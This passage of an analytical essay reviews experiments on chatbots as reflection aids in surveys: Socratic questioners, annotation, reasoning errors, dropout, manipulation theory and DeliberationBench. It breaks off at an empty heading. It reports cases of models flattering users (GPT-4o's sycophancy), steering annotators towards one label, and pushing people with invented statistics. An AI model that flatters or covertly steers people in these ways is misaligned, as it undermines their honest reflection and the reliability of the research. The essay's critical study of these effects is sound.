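A survey given immediately after the conversation in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would have measured the shift at or near its height. People would have appeared more interested in personal success than they said they were a few minutes later. The questionnaire didn't mention the dilemmas, so the effect had spread from one story to people's general descriptions of themselves.

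A short delay might be enough to avoid this, but it isn't clear what respondents should do during it. Participants wrote their advice between the conversation and the questionnaire, so the shift lasted at least that long while they were still working on the same dilemma. It disappeared after they had turned to a new one. Perhaps it needed only a few more minutes to fade, or perhaps the new dilemma brought other values to mind. If the change of subject mattered, a respondent who waited ten minutes while still thinking about the conversation could give much the same answer as one who replied at once.

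Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the interaction or again after a delay. Waiting is a drawback for factual questions, because people may forget what they learned. It also doesn't remove every kind of influence. In Velez and colleagues' social media test, most of the effect of a slanted conversation remained after three weeks. And a citizens' assembly that votes at the end of a session decides while any passing shift is still present, even if its members would vote differently a week later.

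Researchers could test how much timing matters by randomly assigning respondents to answer straight after the aid, after an unrelated task, or a week later. Each person would answer at only one of these times, so they couldn't repeat an earlier answer for consistency. A short factual quiz alongside the question would show whether people in the later groups had forgotten what they learned. The survey would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift as large as the smallest one in Rahman and colleagues' study, and about 800 in each group for a shift as small as the one in the voice study.

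## Experiments with models that only ask questions

A Socratic questioner should influence respondents less than a neutral discussion partner, because it contributes no facts or arguments of its own. Lara and Deckers hoped that questioning would also help people understand their own judgments better. In trials so far, questioning has changed many answers. People with extreme views became more moderate in one set of experiments, but answers became slightly more extreme in another. Questioning did little to correct common reasoning errors.

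### Questions about a label

Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, tested a Socratic questioner on *annotation*, which means labelling examples that developers use to train AI systems. The task had correct answers, so they could check whether questioning improved people's answers. Each of 133 Americans decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic and whether a sentence expressed a particular relation. One such question was whether a sentence reporting that Litvinenko died of poisoning at home in London expresses that he lived in London.

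Participants then discussed each label with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, and labelled the text again. They had to send at least two messages per text. The prompt gave the model the person's label and how confident they were in it, and told it to work through a loop:

1. The person makes a claim based on their label.
2. The model asks about errors or ambiguities in the reasoning, one question at a time. It can pose counter-examples.
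3. The person answers.
4. If the answers reveal an inconsistency, the model asks the person to revise the claim, and the loop starts again.
5. If the reasoning holds up, the model encourages the person to go on and label the text.

The model had to keep each message to three sentences, draw no conclusions about the text and supply no outside information. These rules distinguish it from annotation tools that suggest a label.

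An official answer exists for 21 of the relation sentences. On these, accuracy rose from 53.52% before the discussion to 64.79% after it. Khadar and colleagues compare this with a 2018 study by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which annotators discussed the same sentences with each other live. In that study, accuracy rose only from 47.16% to 48.86%.

The improvement was from 38 correct labels out of 71 before the discussion to 46 after it, or 65%. The whole gain came from people switching to "not expressed", which was the official answer for 45 of the 71. Someone who gave that label every time without reading the sentences would have scored 63%. The model also sometimes wrongly told people that the text had to state the relation explicitly, and it told one participant that "not expressed" was the more accurate label. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model steering people towards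 "not expressed", which would have lowered accuracy if most of the sentences had expressed the relation.

The comparison with live discussion also has problems. In the earlier study, "not expressed" was the official answer for 74% of the labels, compared with 63% in the new one, and people in both studies did worse on those sentences. If we apply the earlier annotators' success rates to the new study's mix of sentences, their accuracy starts at about 54%, the same as in the new study, and ends at about 55%. The gap in final accuracy then shrinks from 16 points to 9. The earlier study also sent texts to discussion only when annotators disagreed enough, so some of the labels in the comparison were never discussed.

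Khadar and colleagues had no control group that relabelled the texts without a discussion. Their participants changed 24% of the relation labels, close to the 23% of people who changed their answer when Jenke and King just repeated a question. Random switching wouldn't normally favour one label so heavily, so the discussions probably had some effect, but its size is unknown without a control group.

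Participants changed 6% of their sarcasm labels, compared with 11% in the earlier study, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sarcasm has no official answers, so nobody can say whether the changes made the labels better.

Participants still became more confident. The share of labels they were "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85% across both tasks, but barely changed in the earlier study. Part of the increase may come from reassurance, since the model's most common kind of message approved the person's label. One participant felt more confident because the chatbot had "understood the distinction once explained". Researchers who ask survey respondents how sure they are could mistake the effect of the model's approval for a firmer opinion.

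The model also restated people's reasoning in almost every message, and Khadar and colleagues found only one case in which a participant pointed out a misunderstanding. They attribute this to the model's skill at summarising. But people may accept a model's reading of them too easily. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot sort respondents' written answers into categories and ask whether it had understood correctly. When it categorised people's reasons for their view of the economy, respondents said yes 96% of the time, but human coders agreed with only 67% of the categories.

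### Extreme views that became more moderate

The working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments on political issues, with 5,000 participants in total. The first asked whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, a public registration of the trial, describes five groups:

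- **Socratic dialogue:** a model asked open-ended questions about the person's argument and gave no answers or opinions.
- **Reflective writing:** participants wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI.
- **Emotional regulation:** a model asked how they felt about the issue and helped them manage those feelings.
- **Grammar correction:** a model improved their writing but did not comment on the argument.
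- **Waiting:** participants did nothing for two minutes, about as long as the dialogue or the writing would take.

Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing or either of the other kinds of AI help did. The comparison with writing suggests that the effect came from the questions and not just from putting reasons into words.

The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which makes it less likely that they had changed their ratings only to seem reasonable. The effects were largest for abortion, the issue on which supporters of the two parties had initially agreed most. The effects were concentrated among people who had little confidence in their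 first answer, tended to follow cues from political leaders and rarely talked to supporters of the other party.

According to an analysis of the transcripts, the dialogues worked by getting people to consider other perspectives and did not improve their arguments. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who chose an end of the scale without much conviction may have needed only a minute to remember arguments for the other side. The finding fits less well with the Socratic ideal, in which questioning exposes weak arguments and people replace them with better ones.

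After a month, results were mixed on whether the moderation had lasted, and there was little sign that it had spread to issues the dialogues had not covered. The limited spread is reassuring for a survey with many questions. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, however, conversations about moral dilemmas affected answers on unrelated policies.

In *Beyond argumentation*, participants felt as much in control of their views after Socratic dialogue as in the other conditions. The paper takes this as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. But feeling in control is weak evidence of autonomy, because Krügel and colleagues found that people often don't notice that a model has influenced them.

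A smaller concern is that some of the data may predate the registration. The registry dates the plan to 26 February 2025, almost three weeks after the listed start of the first experiment.

### An interview that made views slightly more extreme

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, found the opposite pattern. In December 2024, they asked 2,243 people whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the United States legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. An AI interviewer asked some of them for their reasons. Its instructions were to ask at most three follow-up questions, avoid leading ones, and find out how strongly people held their views and whether counter-arguments might change them.

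One group answered each question on a seven-point scale, explained the answer to the interviewer, and answered the same question again later in the survey. A second group got a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", instead of the interview. A third group got no follow-up.

Compared with no follow-up, the interview led more people to change their answer, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. On average, the changes moved people further from the middle of the scale. The table shows the size of this effect in steps on the scale, compared with no follow-up.

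| Follow-up | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| AI interview | +0.064 | +0.045 |
| Fixed "why" question | +0.057 | +0.024 |

These effects are small. A figure of 0.064 is equivalent to about six more people in every hundred moving one step outwards. The fixed question had almost the same effect on immigration and about half the effect on tariffs, although both of its estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. It is therefore unclear whether the AI was responsible, as being asked for reasons may be enough to make some people firmer in their views.

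Another group is more relevant to reflection aids because its members talked to the interviewer before they first answered the question. Their answers on immigration were 0.35 of a step more favourable to legal status than those of the other groups, an effect size of about 0.18, but their answers on tariffs showed no such difference. The interviewer argued for neither side, yet it moved the average on immigration more than several of the neutral discussion partners did in earlier experiments. The interview may not be the only cause, since members of this group were also told in the survey that they had now "thought it through" before they were asked for their answer.

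The interviewer broke at least one of its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. An automated check flagged it for correcting respondents in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their views in about 5%, but Austin and colleagues think these figures are overestimates.

### How both results could be right

The two sets of results could both be true of the same people, even though they seem contradictory. *Beyond argumentation* reports what happened to participants who began with extreme views, while Austin and colleagues averaged over everyone. Any change of view moves people at the end of a scale towards the midpoint and people at the midpoint away from it.

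Suppose 100 people answer on a seven-point scale, and 20 of them start at either end. After some questions, ten of those 20 move one step towards the middle, and 16 of the other 80 move one step away from it. Those who started at the ends have moved half a step towards the middle on average. But across all 100 people, the average distance from the midpoint has risen by (16 − 10) / 100 = 0.06 steps, which is about what Austin and colleagues found on immigration. They could test this explanation by grouping participants by their first answer and comparing each group with people who gave the same answer but had no follow-up.

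The questions may also have differed in an important way, because the Socratic dialogues apparently got people to think about other perspectives as well as their own reasons. Someone who is asked only why they hold a view will probably think of reasons for it, and may become surer of it. The fixed question in Austin and colleagues' experiment asked only this, and answers still seemed to move outwards. But the two models' instructions were not that different. Both models were told to probe people's reasons without giving an opinion, and Austin and colleagues' interviewer was also supposed to ask about counter-arguments. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to explain either why they hold their view or what a sensible opponent would say.

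The Socratic dialogues may also have looked moderating because of what researchers compared them with. If writing a paragraph in support of your own view makes you more extreme, a dialogue that has no effect will seem moderating by comparison. The grammar-correction group might have the same problem, since its members presumably wrote out an argument for the model to correct. The comparison with the group that waited for two minutes therefore matters most here.

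The choice of issues probably explains less of the difference in results. The Socratic dialogues moderated extreme views on four American political issues, while views polarised on two others, immigration and tariffs. There is no obvious reason why questions about these two should harden people's views when questions about abortion do not, though immigration and tariffs may be special, particularly in the month after a presidential election.

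If people's starting positions mainly explain how their answers shift, researchers shouldn't describe a Socratic questioner as either moderating or polarising. They would need to report how people moved from each point on the scale.

### Questions and reasoning errors

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, compared a model that asks questions with one that gives answers. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) analyses the responses of 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, who worked through scenarios designed to produce well-known reasoning errors. One group had no AI, and another could choose whether to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two more groups had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question. For one of these groups, the chatbot helped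 freely and could recommend an answer. For the other, it was a "Reflective Guide" that responded with open-ended questions, such as what the person was assuming or how the problem would look from the opposite perspective, and could also explain common decision-making traps.

The scenarios tested four errors:

- **Sunk cost:** sticking with a choice because you have already paid for it. A volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a better room becomes available for nothing. Some participants read that the club had already paid £300 or $300, and others that it had paid only £30 or $30.
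- **Outcome bias:** judging a decision by its result. A taxi driver sensibly takes the more reliable route to the airport, and the passenger either catches the flight or misses it. Participants choose a route for the next trip.
- **Anchoring:** letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Participants say whether the number of babies born in the US each day is above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimate the number.
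- **Decoy effect:** changing your choice because of an extra option that nobody should want, in this case an overpriced magazine subscription.

BIT measured each error by comparing people who saw the two versions of a scenario. The table gives the difference between the versions, so a larger number means a larger error.

| Error | No AI | Model that asks | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 29 | 24 | 16 |
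| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 25 | 10 |
| Anchoring (births per day, median) | 23,600 | 19,600 | 800 |
| Decoy effect (percentage points) | 10 | 17 | 30 |

The model that asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the errors. Three of the estimated effects were reductions, so it may have helped a little. The model that gave answers greatly reduced three errors but made the decoy effect worse. When the decoy was present, this model could correctly explain how the decoy worked and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote.

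Respondents who don't know a fact can't reason their way to it in a few minutes, even when a model asks them questions. This is clearest in the anchoring results. About 9,900 babies are born in the US each day. Among people who saw the low anchor, the median guess was about 600 without AI, about 300 with the model that asked questions, and about 8,800 with the model that gave answers, which presumably gave them roughly the right number.

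But people can copy a good answer without reasoning any better themselves. BIT later gave everyone new sunk-cost and decoy scenarios without AI, and people who had used either model did no better than those who hadn't used one.

BIT also included a moral question, and the questioning model did seem to affect the answers. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order. Without AI, approval of switching the train to another track was about 71 points higher than approval of shoving a man in front of it. With the questioning model, the gap was about 56 points. Approval of switching hardly changed, but approval of shoving rose from roughly 14% to 27%.

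BIT suggests that the questions made people notice how similar the two cases were and answer more consistently. That explanation requires people to have both cases in mind, but the analysis appears to use only each person's first answer, comparing people who saw the shoving case first with people who saw the switching case first. If so, they had not yet seen the other case when they answered. Perhaps being asked to consider the opposite perspective weakened people's immediate objection to shoving someone. That could be reflection or a nudge away from whatever they thought first, although such a nudge should also have lowered approval of switching.

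### People who leave before the end

The trolley result may also depend on who stayed in the experiment. In BIT's trial, 94% of people without AI finished, compared with 83% of those with an optional chatbot, 70% of those who had to use the model that gave answers, and 65% of those who had to use the one that asked questions. Most of the extra dropout seems to come from making people chat at all, and only a little from the questioning. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply, and the typical time to finish rose from six minutes to almost ten.

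Much lighter questioning can also make people drop out. Barari and colleagues had a chatbot ask at most one follow-up for each main question, and recruited people until 601 had finished in each of three groups. In the group without follow-ups, 43 people (7% of those who started) dropped out. When the chatbot only checked that it had understood, 64 (10%) did, and when it asked people to elaborate, 88 (13%) did. (The paper's main text gives the 88 to the wrong group, but its appendix has the correct figures.) Requests to elaborate raised drop-out mainly at the first question, which suggests that people who disliked them left early and the rest got used to them.

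Selective drop-out is a problem because it can make the groups' results differ even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 people in each group see the trolley case with the shove, and 140 of them approve of it whatever happens. Without AI, 940 finish. If people who approve and people who don't are equally likely to leave, 14% of the finishers approve. With the questioning model, only 650 finish. If all 350 who leave disapprove, 140 of the 650 finishers approve, or about 22%, which is about eight points higher than without AI.

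The reverse could happen with switching. If 850 of 1,000 people approve of switching and all 350 who leave are approvers, 500 of the 650 who finish approve, or 77%. The gap between the two cases would fall from 71 points to 55, almost exactly as in BIT's trial.

This is an extreme example, and there is no obvious reason why objectors should leave in one case and approvers in the other. It also doesn't reproduce the separate figures, since 27% of the 650 finishers approving of the shove would mean about 175 approvers, and the example has only 140. The questions therefore probably changed some people's answers, but we can't say how many. In BIT's own worst-case calculations, some of its results also shrank substantially or reversed. The finishers in the different groups were similar in age, education and other background characteristics, which is mildly reassuring, but people of the same age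 and education can still differ in how they feel about a chatbot questioning their morals.

Asking everyone for an unaided answer at the start would show whether the people who left had different opinions from those who stayed. This would not completely solve the problem, because people who hate having their views questioned may be both less likely to change their minds and more likely to leave. If so, the results from those who stayed would make questioning look more effective than it is.

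Drop-out can be low. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, only 10 of 2,253 people failed to finish, and all of them left before the part with the AI interviews. Those interviews roughly doubled the typical length of the survey, but there were only two, and everyone received $3. Barari and colleagues suggest a skip button, so that people tired of the chatbot can pass over a question without abandoning the survey. Researchers would then have to keep people who skip in their assigned groups, because removing them would bring back the same bias. Researchers could also ask anyone who wants to leave to answer the main question first.

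## When a changed answer counts as reflection

Lyu and colleagues' results with opposed models showed that an answer can last for weeks without being the one a person would reach on reflection, so researchers need better signs of reflection than stability. They could look at the reasons people give for a new answer, whether people's beliefs became more accurate, how well the answer fits their other views, and the process that led to it. Philosophers have written about all four for decades, mostly in relation to advertisers and governments.

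### Reasons the person endorses

Someone who changes an answer for a reason they can state and endorse seems to have reflected. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) uses this idea to explain what is troubling about nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented but not the options themselves. For example, a school cafeteria might put the fruit first because students tend to take whatever they see first, but no student would give its position as a reason to want it. Bovens argues that people are less than fully autonomous when they act because of something they don't endorse as making the action desirable. New information that gives someone a reason to change passes this test, and so does a picture that makes an existing reason more vivid.

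One of Bovens's examples suggests how to apply the test. People buying a car often add an expensive radio that they would never pay for a day later. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent, either by refusing the radio or by deciding that it would be worth buying the next day too. Researchers could likewise tell respondents how a reflection aid had influenced them. Suppose a model discussed safeguards with everyone who first opposed assisted dying, but never mentioned how hard family pressure is to detect. After the respondents answered, researchers would tell them this, show them the missing argument and ask again. Those who kept their new answer for the same reason would have a better claim to have reflected than those who dropped it.

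Without some such step, endorsement is weak evidence, because a model can produce it. Klingefjord and colleagues' participants approved values cards that the model had written, and most of Krügel and colleagues' participants believed they would have given the same answer without ChatGPT's advice. A discussion partner that ends by summarising the respondent's view also gives them a ready-made answer if the survey then asks for reasons. A reason isn't suspect just because it came from the model, since people get many of their best reasons from others. It matters more whether they still accept the reason after hearing the best reply to it.

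### When influence becomes manipulation

People may also endorse a reason only because someone manipulated them into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they describe it as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. A chatbot could do any of these. The slanted autocomplete tool came closest to bypassing reason, because it influenced even people who accepted none of its suggestions. A model that invents a statistic tricks the respondent, and one that keeps reopening the question until the respondent gives in applies pressure.

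The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, or a choice against one's own better judgment. Claudia Mills instead describes the manipulator's attitude. On her account, a manipulator treats reasons as tools for influencing people, and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. This is a fair description of a model told to get agreement by any means.

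Neutral models are a harder case because many accounts of manipulation require intent. Nobody told the models in Rahman and colleagues' experiment to make people more interested in personal success. The encyclopedia entry describes several ways to treat systems without human intentions, one of which is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulative influence. This approach seems the most useful for surveys because nobody has to decide whether a chatbot has intentions. Researchers who never checked an aid for slant could be at fault even if they had no preferred result.

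Accuracy doesn't rule out manipulation either. The entry suggests that even purely informational nudges might manipulate people through the choice of which information to include. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. A briefing on foreign aid that gives only budget figures could similarly lead people to judge aid by its cost.

Every briefing has to select something and start somewhere, but researchers can't use this to justify putting a favoured argument first. Defenders of nudges likewise argue that some influence is unavoidable, and the entry answers them with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and he takes advantage of this to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the push.

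Bovens would also want respondents to be able to notice the influence as it happens. If a government announced that it would insert subliminal images into television programmes, viewers still couldn't notice any particular image, but a watchful student can see that the cafeteria has put the fruit first. A general warning that chatbots may be biased is like the government's announcement. Respondents can read everything the model writes, but they can't see which arguments it left out, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that people are very poor at noticing errors. A reviewed list of the main arguments on each side, given after the conversation, would at least let a watchful respondent spot the omissions.

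### Movement towards the truth

Hewitt and colleagues' main worries about language models include political bias, the loss of people's autonomy, and influence that is disconnected from the truth. On factual questions, researchers can check for such influence by testing whether people's beliefs became more accurate. The check works best with a mixture of true and false statements, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trials, because making people more inclined to believe everything would then not improve their accuracy.

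Most survey questions also involve values, so researchers can't just mark the final answer right or wrong. They can ask separately about the facts and the values behind it. Suppose a respondent believes that foreign aid takes 26% of the federal budget and thinks 10% would be right. They should answer "too much". If they learn that the true figure is about 1% and still think 10% would be right, they should now answer "too little". If they answer "about the right amount" instead, they may have revised their view of what is right or picked up the model's opinion along with the fact. Asking about the ideal share before and after the briefing or dialogue would help to distinguish these possibilities.

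People can also become more accurate without reflecting. In BIT's trial, the model that gave answers almost eliminated the anchoring error by telling people roughly how many babies are born each day. Some of Khadar and colleagues' annotators may have improved because the model steered them towards the label that was usually correct. A useful check is whether people would have given different answers if the facts had been different. Costello and colleagues had a little evidence of this kind, since their model did not lower belief in conspiracies that really happened. Researchers could get more by including cases where the respondent's first answer is right and testing whether the model leaves that answer unchanged.

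### Fit with the person's other judgments

The American political philosopher John Rawls described moral reflection as a process of mutual adjustment between judgments and principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts from *considered judgments*, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not upset or frightened, and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that would explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they can revise either one. They reach *reflective equilibrium* when their principles and judgments agree.

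In the *narrow* version of reflective equilibrium, people mostly make the opinions they started with more consistent. Rawls preferred the *wide* version, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from other fields. Nobody could finish this task, certainly not in a ten-minute survey, but a reflection aid might help someone make a little progress. Researchers would see that progress as fewer conflicts among the person's answers. For example, someone who calls foreign aid excessive but would keep every programme might come to accept the total spending or find a programme to cut.

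Bovens would similarly call a change in someone's preferences genuine only if it fits their other preferences and is resilient. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes stops wanting them. If he still likes juicy summer fruit in general, the change doesn't fit his other preferences. If he would start eating grapes again once someone lowered the vine, it isn't resilient. A respondent who says the foreign aid budget is about right but still objects to everything in it is a bit like the fox, because the answer doesn't fit their other views.

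Yet there is usually more than one way to make a set of judgments consistent, and a model can influence which one a person finds. The respondent who opposes assisted dying because of family pressure but would let patients refuse life support might resolve the conflict by accepting assisted dying, or by wanting stricter rules on refusing life support. Their choice may depend largely on which of the two cases a Socratic questioner treats as settled when it raises the conflict. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up, and that there may be no single equilibrium even for one person.

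Long practice at this sort of reflection doesn't seem to remove the problem. The encyclopedia entry cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Researchers using a Socratic questioner should therefore vary the order of its questions and see whether people end up with different answers.

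Critics of reflective equilibrium also object that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be fiction. Catherine Elgin warns that beliefs may support each other only because the person has ignored whatever counts against them. This could easily happen if a model supplied both a principle and the examples that illustrate it. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, requires background theories to have some support apart from the judgments they are meant to back up. A survey could borrow this idea by asking about related cases that the model never mentioned. If the person's new principle also matched their judgments about those cases, the match would be stronger evidence of reflection.

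### A fair process

People who disagree about foreign aid may still agree on a fair way to think it over. Researchers would have some evidence that the process is fair if people on both sides approved the materials and instructions before seeing any results, and if the answers of a new sample going through the same process shifted in roughly the same direction.

A conversation can be unfair even when its rules are fair. In Frantzi and colleagues' voice study, GPT-4o seemed to argue one side better than the other, which nobody would have discovered from the instructions. Knowing that the process was fair also helps us interpret the average answer more than any one respondent's, since that person may have misunderstood the best argument or stopped listening.

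Deliberative Polls are the best-known attempt at such a process. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them at Stanford in the 1980s, and organisers have since run more than 150 in 50 countries. Between the two surveys, a representative sample reads vetted arguments for and against each proposal, discusses them in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. In recent online versions, groups typically have 5 to 12 members, and software limits each speaking turn to 45 seconds.

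Answers in a Deliberative Poll can change for reasons other than the deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two online polls with control groups, whose members answered both surveys but did nothing in between. In the 2023 poll, on how AI chatbots should behave, the typical question's variance (a measure of how much people's answers differ) fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% in the control group. In the 2022 poll, on the metaverse, it fell by less with deliberation (4.0%) than without (6.8%), and it rose on 28 of the 71 questions. Convergence is therefore a poor sign of deliberation, since asking people again produces some of it.

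Goyal and colleagues suggest also measuring how far people change places with each other. If everyone becomes one point more favourable to a proposal, their order stays the same. If some supporters develop doubts while some sceptics come round, the order changes, even if the average and the spread do not. The researchers measure this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of participants:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

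In the 2023 poll, the median τ was 0.327 with deliberation and 0.385 without. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ) / 2, so about 66% of pairs kept it with deliberation and 69% without. The difference is small, but τ was lower with deliberation on 41 of the 44 questions.

Goyal and colleagues think this reshuffling may show that people engaged with the arguments, which is plausible for a balanced discussion. It would be weaker evidence of engagement after a conversation with a chatbot, because a model directed to argue against each person's first answer, as Velez and colleagues' model was, would also reshuffle people.

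Even in Deliberative Polls, it isn't clear how much people respond to the reasons and how much to the mood of the group. Goyal and colleagues had language models code 6,232 statements from another poll, at 38 American colleges and universities, as supporting (scored 2), neutral (1) or opposing (0). Groups whose average score was half a point higher ended up about 0.8 points more favourable to the proposal on a scale of 0–10. People who had said nothing about the proposal also moved, by about three-quarters as much. This could be persuasion or conformity. The association was stronger in groups that backed up their statements more, which favours persuasion, but the coding counted examples and anecdotes as backing, and anecdotes can move people without being good evidence.

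### Testing chatbots against Deliberative Polls

Hewitt and colleagues used Deliberative Polls as the standard for DeliberationBench, the largest test so far of whether chatbots influence people in a desirable way. Their idea is that a model's influence on someone should resemble that of a Deliberative Poll on the same topic, as Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* People can accept this standard without agreeing on which way opinion should move.

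The researchers took their standard from four polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 American participants in total and covered 65 proposals. Of the proposals, 29 came from the *America in One Room* polls and concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 came from the 2023 poll on chatbots, which Stanford researchers ran with Meta, and concerned matters such as whether chatbots should seem human.

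For the new experiment, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans. Each used a 0-to-10 scale to rate the proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to a chatbot, and then rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked about travel. The travel group was especially important for the questions about chatbots, because talking to a chatbot about anything might change people's views of chatbots.

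The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They wanted to measure the models' ordinary behaviour, so for the policy conversations they instructed the models only not to reveal their name or maker. Participants were given an opening message, which they could edit, asking the model to be a discussion partner. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said afterwards that their views had changed.

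For each proposal, the researchers then compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained or lost support in the polls tended to move in the same direction after the conversations. If there were no relationship, an association this strong would turn up by chance about 2% of the time for the *America in One Room* proposals (p = 0.02) and 1% of the time for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The association is therefore probably real, but these p-values don't measure how close the match was.

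The travel group's shifts had no detectable association with those in the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the discussion group's association came from discussing the issue. They are probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the association was stronger in the discussion group would be more convincing than finding a significant association in that group but not in the travel group.

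### Where the resemblance ends

Opinions moved closer together in the polls, where their standard deviation fell by 0.13, but spread out after conversations with the models. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 after conversations about the *America in One Room* proposals and by 0.10 after those about chatbots. The rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. Goyal and colleagues' control groups also suggest that deliberation caused only part of the fall in standard deviation in the polls.

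The results for political parties are clearer. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02). It widened by 0.03 points after the conversations, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Average opinion can move by the same amount even when the parties move differently. Suppose Democrats start at 7 on a proposal and Republicans at 4, with equal numbers of each. In a Deliberative Poll, Democrats rise to 7.1 and Republicans to 5.1. After a chatbot conversation, Democrats rise to 7.6 and Republicans to 4.6. Average opinion rises by 0.6 points both times, but the gap between the parties shrinks from 3 points to 2 in the poll and stays at 3 after the conversation. The two results would look identical in DeliberationBench's main comparison.

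Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, because a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this, but it fits Frantzi and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o was sycophantic in almost every conversation without an assigned position. A simpler possible explanation is that Republicans and Democrats in a Deliberative Poll meet and explain themselves to each other, which even a blunt chatbot wouldn't provide.

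The six models influenced people in similar ways, although participants liked some much more than others. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these measures. Hewitt and colleagues find the similarity in influence reassuring, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed fairly large differences. A benchmark meant to check new models would need far more participants to detect a moderately worse one.

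### What a similar direction can show

Hewitt and colleagues infer that the models' influence was "broadly epistemically desirable", meaning roughly that it improved people's beliefs. They argue that Deliberative Polls change minds mainly through good influences, such as information, reflection and discussion. Because the models moved average opinion in similar directions, there is some reason to think their influence was good too.

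The second step is the weaker one. Kroner Dale and colleagues describe the benchmark as procedural, but it measures the direction in which opinions moved. A directed model could pass by pushing everyone towards the result of the original poll, using invented statistics if necessary. The researchers concede that a model might move people in the right direction by bad means, such as using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They therefore recommend also testing whether people's beliefs become more accurate and whether models represent different viewpoints fairly.

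Deliberative Polls and chatbot conversations could also shift opinions in similar directions for a shared reason that has little to do with deliberation. Experts write the polls' briefing materials, and language models learn from text that presumably includes a good deal of expert opinion. If most experts favour accelerating geothermal energy, both the briefing and the chatbot may argue for it well. People would then move the same way even if one group weighed the case carefully and the other simply accepted it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the choice of briefing materials can't be neutral in any absolute sense.

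They also point out that Deliberative Polls come from Western liberal democratic traditions and that all their data are American. Old results can also go out of date, and they left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. The standard also assumes that another random sample would have moved in roughly the same way after its own deliberation.

A model might sometimes do better than the poll by giving people an important fact that the briefing left out, and so move them in the opposite direction. Penalising it for this would be a mistake, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They would be most suspicious of differences that benefit the company that made the model. Such differences are a real possibility because more than half the proposals concern chatbots, including whether they should use people's past conversations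 to personalise replies.

Kroner Dale and colleagues would treat a correlation of zero, or especially a negative one, as a cause for concern, but they don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal and don't want developers to train models to match the polls. That seems the right way to use DeliberationBench. If a model consistently moved people away from where deliberation took them, that would need explaining, but a model that passed could still have persuaded people by bad means.

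A closer test would randomly assign people from one sample to a Deliberative Poll, a conversation with a model, or the poll's briefing alone. Researchers could then compare who changed their answers and by how much, ask everyone for their reasons, and test their knowledge with the same quiz. Comparisons with the briefing group would show whether talking with people or a model added anything to reading.

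### A model that mediates between people

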